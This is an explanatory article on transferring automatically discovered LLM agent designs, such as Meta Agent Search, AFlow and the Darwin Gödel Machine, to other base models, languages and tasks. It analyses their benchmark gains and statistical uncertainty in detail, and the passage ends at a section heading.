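# Transfer of automatically discovered agent designs to other models, languages and tasks

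## What is an automatically discovered agent design, and how is its transfer tested?

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, repeatedly acting on files, websites or other software and reading the result. The language model is the agent's *base model*. The *agent design*, also called a scaffold or a harness, is everything around the base model that a person or a program can edit as text or code, such as prompts, tools, memory and workflow. Engineers write many agent designs by hand. In automated search, a language model instead proposes changes to a design, and scores on a set of tasks determine which changes stay. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named this line of research in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and argued that learned designs would in time replace hand-made ones, as learned features had done in computer vision.

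A search of this kind usually uses one base model and one set of tasks. People may want to use the resulting design with a newer model, or for work that is very different from those tasks. A transfer test measures whether the design keeps its advantage after such a change.

### The parts of an agent

A base model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started its search from a coding agent with only two tools: a Bash tool, which runs commands in the computer's shell (its text command line), and an edit tool, which displays and changes files. To repair a bug, the agent receives one prompt with the location of the code, a description of the problem and the project's testing framework. The model then writes a command, such as a search for the function mentioned in the bug report. The surrounding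 code runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next command. After some rounds, the model edits a file, runs the tests and stops.

This loop doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) expresses the division between model and design in symbols. An agent system has an architecture Γ, which sets the order of the steps and any division of work among several agents. Each node in the architecture has a base model ψ, a context C (the prompt and the memory) and a set of tools W. The design consists of Γ, C and W.

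Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, divide the design more finely, into seven types of file: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's turns, such as a check before the agent may finish), skills (reusable procedures), the settings of helper agents, and long-term memory. They separate the files so that when a change touches only one, a shift in the score can be traced to that file in a later round and the change undone.

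### How a search finds a design

Hu and colleagues name three parts of any such search. The *search space* is the set of designs that the search can express. A search that may rewrite only prompts cannot discover a new workflow. A search over program code can in principle express any design. The *search algorithm* determines how the search explores that space, including how it balances refining good designs against trying unfamiliar ones. The *evaluation function* scores each design, usually by the share of tasks it solves, though cost, speed or safety could count as well.

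In operation, these parts form a loop:

1. The search begins with a *seed design*, often a deliberately bare one, or with a handful of known designs.
2. An *optimiser*, itself a language model or an agent, reads earlier designs and their results and proposes a change.
3. The *executor*, the base model that runs the design, attempts a set of tasks with the changed design.
4. The evaluation function scores the attempts.
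5. The search keeps the new design, stores it in an archive or discards it, and goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out. The design that it finally selects is the *evolved design*.

Systems differ in which earlier agents they keep. Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search adds each new agent to an archive, which the optimiser consults before writing the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that acts as its own optimiser by rewriting its own code, also keeps an archive. An agent is more likely to be picked as the next parent if it has a higher score and fewer offspring, so a mediocre agent can become an ancestor of the best one. Lin and colleagues keep a single line of descent. Their optimiser predicts which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break, and the next round's results either confirm the edit or lead to its removal.

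Scoring an agent requires running it on many tasks. To limit this work on one of their two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues try each new agent on 10 tasks, give 50 more to those that do well enough, and go up to 200 only for the best performers. Scores from fewer tasks are noisier, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models do the optimiser's job, withheld a set of test tasks from every search. Most of the final designs scored lower on those tasks than the best validation score the optimiser had seen during the search. Ursekar and colleagues could not separate the effect of lucky selection from that of a difference between the two sets of tasks. Either way, part of a gain can disappear on new tasks of the same kind, even when the model and language stay the same.

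### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in the transfer experiments:

- **SWE-bench Verified** tests whether an agent can resolve real issues from open-source Python projects, on 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable.
- **Polyglot** tests coding in several languages, among them C++, Rust and Python, mostly by asking for a solution from scratch in a single file.
- **Terminal-Bench** tests work at the command line, from compiling code to configuring systems; *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes 89 hand-made tasks, each with its own software environment and automatic checks.
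- **SWE-rebench** tests the same skill as SWE-bench on newer issues, which an automated pipeline collects so that models are less likely to have met the solutions in training.
- **ARC**, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, tests whether a system can infer from a few examples the rule that turns one grid pattern into another, and apply it to a new grid.

### Frozen transfer

The simplest test is *frozen transfer*: run the evolved design in a new setting without any further search. The model and tasks used in the search are the *source*, and those to which the design is moved are the *target*. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved a design with GPT-5.4 and ran it unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it solved 73.8% of the tasks, compared with 70.0% for the seed design. Some experiments also resume the search after the transfer. *VERSE* (2026), for example, reports both frozen scores and scores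 after two more rounds of search with the new executor. The later scores are useful to anyone who can run the extra rounds, but they combine the effects of the transferred design and the additional search.

A design can be transferred to a new base model, programming language, benchmark or domain. The example above changes the base model. The language changes when a design evolved on Python tasks has to work on C++. Lin and colleagues changed the benchmark, taking a design from Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench Verified. Hu and colleagues changed the domain, taking agents that their search had found on mathematics problems and giving them reading-comprehension questions.

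Experiments seldom vary only one of these axes. Moving from SWE-bench Verified to Polyglot changes the benchmark and adds new languages. A new base model may also work at a different speed. Lin and colleagues warn that their search had fitted the step budget and time limit to GPT-5.4 at one reasoning setting. At a higher setting, more attempts timed out, and every time-out counted as a failure, which lowers the measured gain for reasons largely unrelated to the content of the prompts or tools.

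### Transferred gain, native gain and retained share

Let S(D, M, T) be the score of design D when base model M runs it on tasks T. Write M′ and T′ for the target model and the target tasks, E for the design evolved on the source, N for a design that a search found on the target itself, and C for some comparison design. Then:

transferred gain = S(E, M′, T′) − S(C, M′, T′)

native gain = S(N, M′, T′) − S(C, M′, T′)

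retained share = transferred gain ÷ native gain

Every score in these formulas is measured on the target. Comparing the evolved design's target score with its own source score would be misleading, because a stronger model or an easier benchmark raises every design's score.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, ran the same search separately for eight programming languages and moved designs between languages. They reported the retained share, which is the transferred design's gain over the seed divided by the native design's gain over the seed. A value of 1 means that the transferred design did as well as the native one, and a negative value means that it did worse than the seed. Values above 1 also occur, because a native search may not find the best possible design; theirs ran for three rounds on 20 tasks per language. The ratio is unstable when the native gain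 is small. With a native gain of one point, an error of one point in the transferred gain changes the retained share by 100 percentage points. Yang and colleagues left Rust out of their transfer matrix for this reason, and Python because its native gain was zero or negative.

Much then hangs on C. Here is an invented example, in which an evolved design from elsewhere scores 45% on the target:

| Comparison design | Its score on the target | Transferred gain |
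|---|---|---|
| Seed | 30% | +15 points |
| Best hand-made design | 46% | −1 point |
| Design searched for on the target | 50% | −5 points |

The same experiment thus yields a large gain, a tie or a clear shortfall, depending on the comparison. The retained share is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, when the comparison is the seed, and −1 ÷ 4, or −25%, when it is the hand-made design. The right row depends on the reader's alternative: the first applies to a team with no agent, the second to a team that already runs a good one, and the third to anyone who has the budget for a new search.

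This problem arises in practice because researchers often choose weak seeds on purpose. Lin and colleagues give their seed a single shell tool, because a seed already fitted to the benchmark would make it impossible to separate the loop's contribution from the seed's. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the Terminal-Bench seed solves 24.1% of the tasks, and the best optimiser raised this by about 22 points to about 46%, closing 29% of the gap to a perfect score. But Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransHarness* that an evolved simple design from this benchmark still trails OpenCode, a mature open-source coding agent, with the same model on the same tasks.

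Xia and colleagues also take the gain itself apart. Let p₀ be the comparison design's success rate, r the share of its failures that the evolved design turns into successes, and q the share of its successes that the evolved design breaks. Then:

gain = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

The evolved design fails a fraction q of the tasks that the comparison design solves, and solves a fraction r of the tasks that the comparison design fails. If the comparison design solves a fraction p₀ of all tasks, the gain is positive only if q is less than r(1 − p₀)/p₀. This limit equals r when the comparison design solves half the tasks, and falls to about 0.37r when it solves 73.2%.

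That figure is the score of the unmodified design in their experiment on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 software tasks. They ran Meta-Harness, an existing search method, on separate source tasks, and the design it found improved the score there. On DeepSWE, the same design gained 12.7 points by fixing failures and lost 16.8 by breaking successes, a net loss of about 4 points. If the starting score had been 50%, fixing the same share of failures and breaking the same share of successes would have produced a gain of about 12 points. A strong base model therefore makes transfer harder simply because it leaves fewer failures to fix and more successes to break.

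### One attempt or many

Agents behave differently from run to run, so the meaning of "solved" has to be settled. *pass@1* is the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt. *pass@k* is the expected share solved at least once in k attempts. The usual way to estimate it goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute the probability that k of those n runs, drawn at random, include at least one success:

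1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and averaging over all tasks gives pass@k. With four runs and one success, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Treating the observed success rate of 25% as exact gives 1 − 0.75², or 44%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

The two measures can give different results for the same design. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use them to distinguish more frequent success on tasks already within reach (elicitation) from success on a wider range of tasks (expansion). In one test, which was to identify the criminal charges in 100 legal cases, the evolved design raised pass@1 by 25 points but pass@64 by only 3. The original design solved 53 cases at least once in 64 attempts, and the evolved design solved 49 of those and 7 others. Kim and colleagues also tested the evolved design,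 unchanged, on three new text-classification datasets. It had a small lead in pass@1 on two of them, but was behind on both in pass@2.

The public Polyglot leaderboard reports pass@2, where the agent gets feedback from the real tests between its two attempts. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 without such feedback, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

### How large a gain has to be

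A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard formula for the standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n tasks that the agent solves. For 200 tasks and a score of 50%, this gives 3.5 percentage points. A transferred gain is the difference between two scores. If the scores are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the gain is about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a gain of 8 points would still be compatible with no gain. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, the standard error is 5.3 points for a score of 50% and 7.5 points for a gain.

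This is the pessimistic case, because most transfer tests give both designs the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the difference on each task. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the difference in the example drops from 5 points back to 3.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found a similar result on SWE-bench Verified and many other benchmarks, where the error of a paired difference was roughly that of a single score. By that rule, a gain on 200 tasks needs to be about 7 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

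Repeated attempts average out the variation in the model's answers but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from zero to one, repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance. These formulas also don't account for variation between searches. Yang and colleagues ran one search per setting, and a second search from the same seed could have ended in a different design.

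### Rival readings

Researchers interpret transfer results differently. Lin and colleagues take the gains that their frozen design kept as a sign of "general engineering experience", and Zhang and colleagues speak of general skill. Yang and colleagues think a design compensates for a base model's avoidable mistakes, such as submitting code that does not compile, in which case it would transfer wherever the same mistakes occur. *VERSE* suggests that frozen gains averaged close to zero in moves between models because fixes for widely shared tool errors carry over but corrections for one model's habits do not. Xia and colleagues attribute the loss on DeepSWE to overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted the design to peculiarities of its source tasks.

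## Did the agents found by Meta Agent Search keep their lead on other tasks and models?

In 2024, Hu and colleagues published Meta Agent Search, one of the first searches to write whole agents in program code. They tested the resulting agents on new tasks and with new base models. The agents kept a large lead on other mathematics problems and a smaller one in reading comprehension, but had no clear lead on general-knowledge or science questions. With new base models, only one of three agents clearly beat the best hand-made design. The scores are dated, since the models used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models from 2024) are now several generations old.

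### How the search wrote its agents

The optimiser, called the meta agent, was a version of GPT-4o listed as "GPT-4" in the paper's tables. It worked inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python, which handled calls to the base model and formatted the prompts. To define an agent, the meta agent had to write only one function, which takes in a task and returns an answer. The function can call the base model any number of times, with different prompts and roles, and combine the replies. For example, one agent from the mathematics search asks the model for a visual representation of the problem, makes a second call to check it, and then uses the representation to solve the problem.

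The archive started with hand-made agents. In each round, the meta agent read the whole archive, proposed an "interestingly new" agent, reviewed its own code twice and had up to five attempts to fix errors. The new agent then ran on GPT-3.5 and was scored on validation questions. A search took 25 rounds and about $500 on ARC, and 30 rounds and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks.

The comparison used seven hand-made agents, but only five of them on ARC. Chain-of-thought asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Self-consistency samples five such answers and combines them, such as by majority vote. Self-Refine lets the model criticize and revise its answer up to five times. In LLM Debate, several copies of the model with different expert roles discuss the question for two rounds. Role Assignment first picks an expert role that suits the question. Of the other two agents,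 one asks for the underlying principles first, and the other collects deliberately different answers.

On the benchmarks used in the search, the evolved agents had their largest leads over the best hand-made agent in reading comprehension (79.4 against 65.8) and mathematics (53.4% against 39.0%). They led by only 3 to 4 points on general-knowledge and science questions. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of those questions and that no workflow could supply it, while its errors in reading and arithmetic were often slips that a second check could catch.

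### From mathematics to other tasks

For the task transfer, they took the three best agents from the search on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and ran them unchanged on seven other benchmarks. GSM8K, GSM-Hard, SVAMP and ASDiv also consist of mathematical word problems. DROP asks questions about a passage of text that often require counting or arithmetic, and its F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. In this table, the "best hand-made" column takes whichever of the seven agents did best on that benchmark:

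| Benchmark | Best hand-made | Dynamic Role-Playing | Structured Multimodal | Interactive Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (source) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 47.4 |
| GSM8K | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| SVAMP | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| ASDiv | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.8 |
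| GPQA | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 29.9 |

The gains of up to 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on GSM-Hard are far larger than chance would explain, since each score's 95% interval extends only about 3 points either way. But both benchmarks are close to the source benchmark, MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. GSM-Hard uses GSM8K problems with larger numbers. On SVAMP and ASDiv, the hand-made agents already solved most problems, and the leads shrink to at most 4.1 and 2.6 points. With these intervals, two independent scores would have to differ by about 4 points on SVAMP and 3 on ASDiv to rule out chance as a likely explanation. Only one of the six leads, the 4.1 points on SVAMP, passes that threshold, and it does so barely.

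There was little to gain on MMLU and GPQA. The Dynamic Role-Playing agent, the best of the three on MGSM, scored 62.4% on MMLU, lower than all seven hand-made agents, including chain-of-thought (65.4%). On GPQA, all three agents scored lower than the best hand-made one, and two scored slightly lower than chain-of-thought. These deficits are small enough to be noise, but they don't fit the statement by Hu and colleagues that the agents "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains". In their appendix, they write more cautiously that the agents outperform or match the hand-made designs outside mathematics. The transferred agent scored higher than the best hand-made one in 16 of the 21 combinations of agent and target, and all five exceptions are on MMLU and GPQA.

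### How much of the reading gain survived

DROP allows a calculation of the retained share, because Hu and colleagues also ran a search on DROP itself. With the best hand-made agent as the comparison:

transferred gain = 71.9 − 65.8 = 6.1 points

native gain = 79.4 − 65.8 = 13.6 points

retained share = 6.1 ÷ 13.6 = 45%

This figure is for the best of the three agents. The other two scored 70.4 and retained 34%. The comparison is also strict, because nobody knows in advance which hand-made agent will do best on a new task. A user choosing by MGSM scores would have picked LLM Debate, which scored only 60.6 on DROP. Measured against LLM Debate, the best transferred agent retained 60%. A search that rewrote only the prompt, but did so on DROP itself, reached 69.1, nearly 3 points below the best transferred agent, which was built for mathematics.

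The margin of error for DROP is probably larger than reported. The reported intervals extend less than one point to either side, which is narrow for 800 questions. If most answers are simply right or wrong, a margin of about 3 points would be normal, and the transferred gain could then be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

The native gain is uncertain too. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran the search three times with the same pair of models. Their evolved agents averaged 71.9 on DROP, against 64.8 for the best starting agent, a native gain of about 7 points instead of 13.6. The best mathematics agent had also scored 71.9 on DROP by transfer, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two experiments used different samples of questions. Still, if the native gain is 7 points, a transferred gain of 6.1 would mean that almost all of the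 gain was kept.

The search that produced the transferred agents had equally variable results. On MGSM, the three repeat runs gained 2.8 points on average, while Hu and colleagues had gained 14.4. They also reached 67.5% on MGSM when they started from an empty archive, 14 points more than when it held the hand-made agents. Another run could therefore have produced much weaker agents than the three that were transferred. El and colleagues also doubt that the archive helped. When the meta agent saw only the starting designs each time and none of its own discoveries, the average over four benchmarks rose from 52.2 to 55.9.

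The hand-made agents may have scored lower than they should have. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, a website that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.2% on DROP and 56.3% on MGSM, while the best hand-made agents in the experiment scored 65.8 and 39.0. The listed MGSM score is also higher than that of the best agent the search found from the usual starting archive. This is weak evidence, because the prompts and question samples probably differ. One possible cause of the low scores is that the framework requires every reply to follow an exact format, which could make correct answers count as failures. If so, an evolved agent that makes several attempts at each question would lose fewer points this way, and part of its lead would come from handling the format requirement better.

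### From GPT-3.5 to other base models

The model transfer used ARC, the grid puzzles. An agent had to write a program that carries out the transformation, and it could run the program on the example grids to see whether it worked. Hu and colleagues limited the puzzles to grids of at most 5 by 5 from the easier public set, with 20 for the search and 60 for the test, and ran each agent five times on the test puzzles. They then took the three agents with the best test scores under GPT-3.5 and gave them to Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 95% intervals:

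| Agent | GPT-3.5 (source) | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.0 ± 2.7 | 4.3 ± 2.2 | 17.7 ± 4.4 | 25.3 ± 5.0 |
| Self-consistency | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 5.3 ± 2.5 | 19.7 ± 4.5 | 26.3 ± 4.9 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 ± 2.7 | 6.3 ± 2.8 | 23.0 ± 5.2 | 39.3 ± 5.5 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.0 ± 2.5 | 30.0 ± 5.2 | 38.7 ± 5.5 |
| Hierarchical Committee | 13.3 ± 3.8 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 32.3 ± 8.9 | 39.7 ± 5.5 |
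| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 ± 3.9 | 9.7 ± 3.3 | 37.0 ± 5.3 | 48.3 ± 5.7 |

Self-Refine was the best hand-made agent on all three new models, though on GPT-4o it tied with one that isn't in the table. Here too, Hu and colleagues write that the evolved agents "consistently outperform" the hand-made ones, "with a substantial gap". That holds for GPT-4o, where all three evolved agents lead by 7 points or more, although two of these leads are within the combined margin of error. On Sonnet, the Dynamic Memory agent leads Self-Refine by 9 points, and the other two are about level with it. On Haiku, all scores are below 10%. One evolved agent is behind Self-Refine there, and the other two are ahead but not clearly. Across the nine combinations of agent and model, the evolved agent scores higher than Self-Refine in seven and clearly higher in two, both with the Dynamic Memory agent.

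Even these two results are less certain than their intervals suggest. The intervals are as wide as 300 independent attempts would produce, but the 300 attempts covered only 60 puzzles. If an agent tends to solve the same puzzles every time, the interval for a score near 40% could extend up to 12 points to either side. However, all the agents presumably faced the same puzzles, which makes the differences between them more reliable than the individual scores.

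The Dynamic Memory agent had a larger lead over the best hand-made agent on GPT-4o (14 points) and Sonnet (9 points) than on GPT-3.5 (4.7 points). Nobody ran a new search on ARC with GPT-4o or Sonnet executing the agents, so it is unclear whether such a search would have found a much better agent or none better at all.

### Why the ranking changed

The Structured Feedback agent came first and the Dynamic Memory agent third on GPT-3.5, but the order was reversed on each of the other models. Hu and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 was poor at judging and improving its own answers and needed an elaborate feedback mechanism, while the more advanced models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement.

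The scores of the hand-made agents partly support this. Self-Refine, a simple feedback loop, scored less than one point higher than chain-of-thought on GPT-3.5, 5 points higher on GPT-4o and 14 points higher on Sonnet. Stronger models apparently benefit more from simply being asked to check their work.

The explanation that GPT-3.5 needed the elaborate feedback has two problems. First, the two agents scored almost the same on GPT-3.5. Out of 300 attempts, the Structured Feedback agent got 41 right (13.7%) and the Dynamic Memory agent got 38 (12.7%). Second, Haiku did no better than GPT-3.5 with any of the hand-made agents, so it should have needed the elaborate feedback too, but it solved 9.7% with the Dynamic Memory agent and 5.0% with the Structured Feedback agent. A simpler possibility is that the Dynamic Memory agent is the better design and chance hid this on GPT-3.5.

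The published code of the Structured Feedback agent gives a further reason for doubt. The agent writes five candidate programs and keeps those that solve at least one example. It then collects comments on each from a simulated human reviewer and three "experts" in efficiency, readability and simplicity, revises each program three times, and bases the final answer on the best three. If all five candidates survive, this takes about 41 calls to the base model, compared with one for chain-of-thought (a later section covers gains from extra computation alone). But before the revision, a step meant to remove repetition splits all the comments into single words, deletes the duplicates and joins the rest in no fixed order, so the model that revises the program receives a jumble of words. If this is the code that ran, the agent's success with GPT-3.5 probably came more from the many candidates and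 the tests on the example grids than from the content of the feedback.

### What later workflow searches found

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, ran the experiment that is missing for ARC. They searched with two different base models, then tested the workflows found with each model on the other. AFlow also writes workflows as code, but it assembles them from ready-made building blocks such as "ensemble", "test" and "review and revise". It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which each node is a complete workflow, and it spends more effort on the branches that have scored well. In every round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes one existing workflow, and the executor runs the new version five times on validation tasks. The search records whether the change helped, so that later changes to the same workflow can take this into account.

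They ran one search with GPT-4o-mini as the executor and one with DeepSeek-V2.5, and tested both workflows on four models. The benchmark was HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. The scores are pass@1:

| Executor in the test | Best hand-made | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 | 94.7 (native) | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 (native) |
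| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Transfer worked much better from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek than in the other direction. On DeepSeek, the GPT-4o-mini workflow beat the best hand-made design by 3.9 points, retaining 83% of the 4.7-point gain from DeepSeek's own workflow. On GPT-4o-mini, the DeepSeek workflow scored 0.8 points below the best hand-made design, while GPT-4o-mini's own workflow scored 3.1 points above it, so the retained share was −26%. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that workflows transfer well in most cases but that different models need different workflows to do their best.

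Both conclusions rest on very few problems. HumanEval has 164 problems, and four fifths of them formed the test set, so one problem is worth about 0.8 points. On GPT-4o-mini, the DeepSeek workflow solved about five fewer problems than the native one, and the gains on GPT-4o and Claude amount to one or two problems. The table does support the general pattern that the native workflow scored highest on both source models. *FlowSteer* (2026) describes a similar result for a trained designer that builds a new workflow for each executor. The designer improved every executor in the test, and improved an executor more when it had also been used in training.

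*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) suggests that a strong model builds workflows that suit an agent of its own ability, and that a weaker agent executes them less well. This could explain such losses when a design moves from a strong model to a weak one. It explains less in AFlow's case, because DeepSeek-V2.5 and GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same on HumanEval without any workflow (88.6% and 87.0%).

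Other searches report more uniform gains, but usually against easier comparisons. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) describes MaAS, a system that learns a set of probabilities for building blocks and uses them to draw a workflow for each question. After a search with GPT-4o-mini, MaAS added 5.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain was 5.6 points when Qwen-2.5-72B ran the workflows and 11.0 when Llama-3.1-70B did. These gains are measured against the same model without any workflow. By that standard, AFlow's one failure would also look like a success, because the DeepSeek workflow beat GPT-4o-mini alone by 3.8 points.

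MaAS also transferred well between tasks. It scored 51.8% on MATH after searching on MATH itself, 51.0% after searching on GSM8K and 50.3% after searching on HumanEval. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 46.3%. If GPT-4o-mini was the executor throughout, MaAS kept 86% of its gain when transferred from GSM8K and 72% from HumanEval, compared with the 45% that a Meta Agent Search agent kept on DROP. An AFlow workflow found on GSM8K scored 49.4% on MATH, while one found on HumanEval scored only 47.2%. The better result for the mathematics workflow fits an observation in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) that such searches converge on a small number of structures for each domain.

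*Strategist* (2026) tested workflows from a search with Qwen3 on more recent models, the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. The workflows won on 7 of 10 benchmarks with GPT-5 and 8 of 10 with Gemini, and cost 35% and 40% less overall. Part of the lead on GPT-5 arose because two of the hand-made workflows, self-refinement and debate, returned malformed answers. Running without errors on a new model is a real advantage, but fixing the output format of the hand-made workflows might remove it. The result therefore does not fully support the conclusion in *Strategist* that the search had captured the structure of the task. Similarly, *Global Optimization and Inference-Time Region Grafting for Agentic Workflows* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that its workflow adapts to a stronger executor because it scores higher with one, but a stronger model raises the score of almost any workflow.

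Newer models have also made it harder for a search to find a gain even on the model and tasks it was run on. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimiser and GPT-4o-mini as the executor. Its agents averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks, while a direct call to GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.8, and the agents did better only on DROP. Meta Agent Search was a competitor to their own method, so they may not have got the best out of it. But *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Meta Agent Search, AFlow and four other systems. With models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain self-consistency with five samples usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The automatic designs brought a significant improvement only on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last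 Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

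## Did the coding agents evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine carry over to other models, benchmarks and languages?

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine separately on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, and the agent from the SWE-bench run transferred much better. It improved the scores of two other base models and kept most of its advantage on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent brought almost no gain with two Claude models, and its gain on SWE-bench was small and uncertain. An agent from a run on Python tasks also worked in other languages. Two successor systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine, have since produced more transfer results, most on small sets of tasks.

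### How the agent rewrites itself

In each of 80 iterations, the search picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's log of a failed task and proposes one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a programmer. The parent then implements the request in its own Python code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. About half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run qualified. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

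Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes in both runs. It also attempted the tasks in the SWE-bench run, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, attempted those in the Polyglot run because it was faster to run. The two searches therefore fitted their agents to different models as well as different benchmarks.

The seed agent's edit tool could only display or overwrite a whole file, so correcting one line meant writing out the entire file again. The model could instead change single lines with standard shell commands, but it had to come up with that approach itself.

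Six successive changes turned this seed into the best SWE-bench agent:

1. The agent checks that its solution is not empty and changes more than test files. If the check fails, it starts again, with up to three attempts in total.
2. The edit tool can display a chosen range of lines.
3. String replacement takes the place of whole-file overwriting. The model gives the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once.
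4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, a summary replaces the older messages.
5. The agent collects up to three candidate solutions and runs the project's existing tests on each, and a model chooses the best.
6. Later attempts see the earlier solutions and their test results, and the model chooses only between candidates with equal test scores.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the system, highlights largely the same additions.

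The Polyglot agent has similar features. It makes up to three attempts, gives each new attempt the test results from earlier ones, and stops when the tests pass. These tests are not the benchmark's own. Its edit tool can also replace a string, insert text and undo a change. However, the tool can still overwrite whole files, and no model compares the attempts at the end.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved. The SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks and the Polyglot scores from the full benchmark of 225.

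| Agent from | Executor in the test | Benchmark | Seed | Evolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 (native) |
| SWE-bench run | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0 | 33.0 | +10.0 |
| SWE-bench run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0 | 59.5 | +40.5 |
| SWE-bench run | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | +14.7 |
| Polyglot run | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | +16.5 (native) |
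| Polyglot run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0 | 33.3 | +1.3 |
| Polyglot run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6 | 36.8 | +1.2 |
| Polyglot run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | +4.5 |

### The SWE-bench agent with other models

The gain of 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about nine times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The gain of 10 points with o3-mini is less certain but likely to be real, because it exceeds the 95% margin of error. That margin is just under 9 points if the scores are independent and probably smaller if they come from the same tasks.

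These tests changed the model but kept the same 200 tasks that the search had used to identify its best agent. A design that had adapted to the peculiarities of those tasks could keep that advantage with any model. The tasks in the published list also come from only three projects, with 153 from the web framework Django and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy.

With the seed agent, the three models scored almost the same, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two Claude models, scored lowest at 19.0%. With the evolved agent, their scores were much further apart, at 33.0%, 50.0% and 59.5%. The seed agent apparently limited the scores of all three models, so the stronger models did clearly better only with the evolved agent. That would also explain why the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than the gain in the original search.

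OpenHands, a hand-made open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one point more than the evolved agent. The search had therefore produced no gain over OpenHands that could transfer. The tests with other models compare the evolved agent only with the seed agent, so they don't show whether it would have beaten a good hand-made agent with o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

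### The Polyglot agent with Claude

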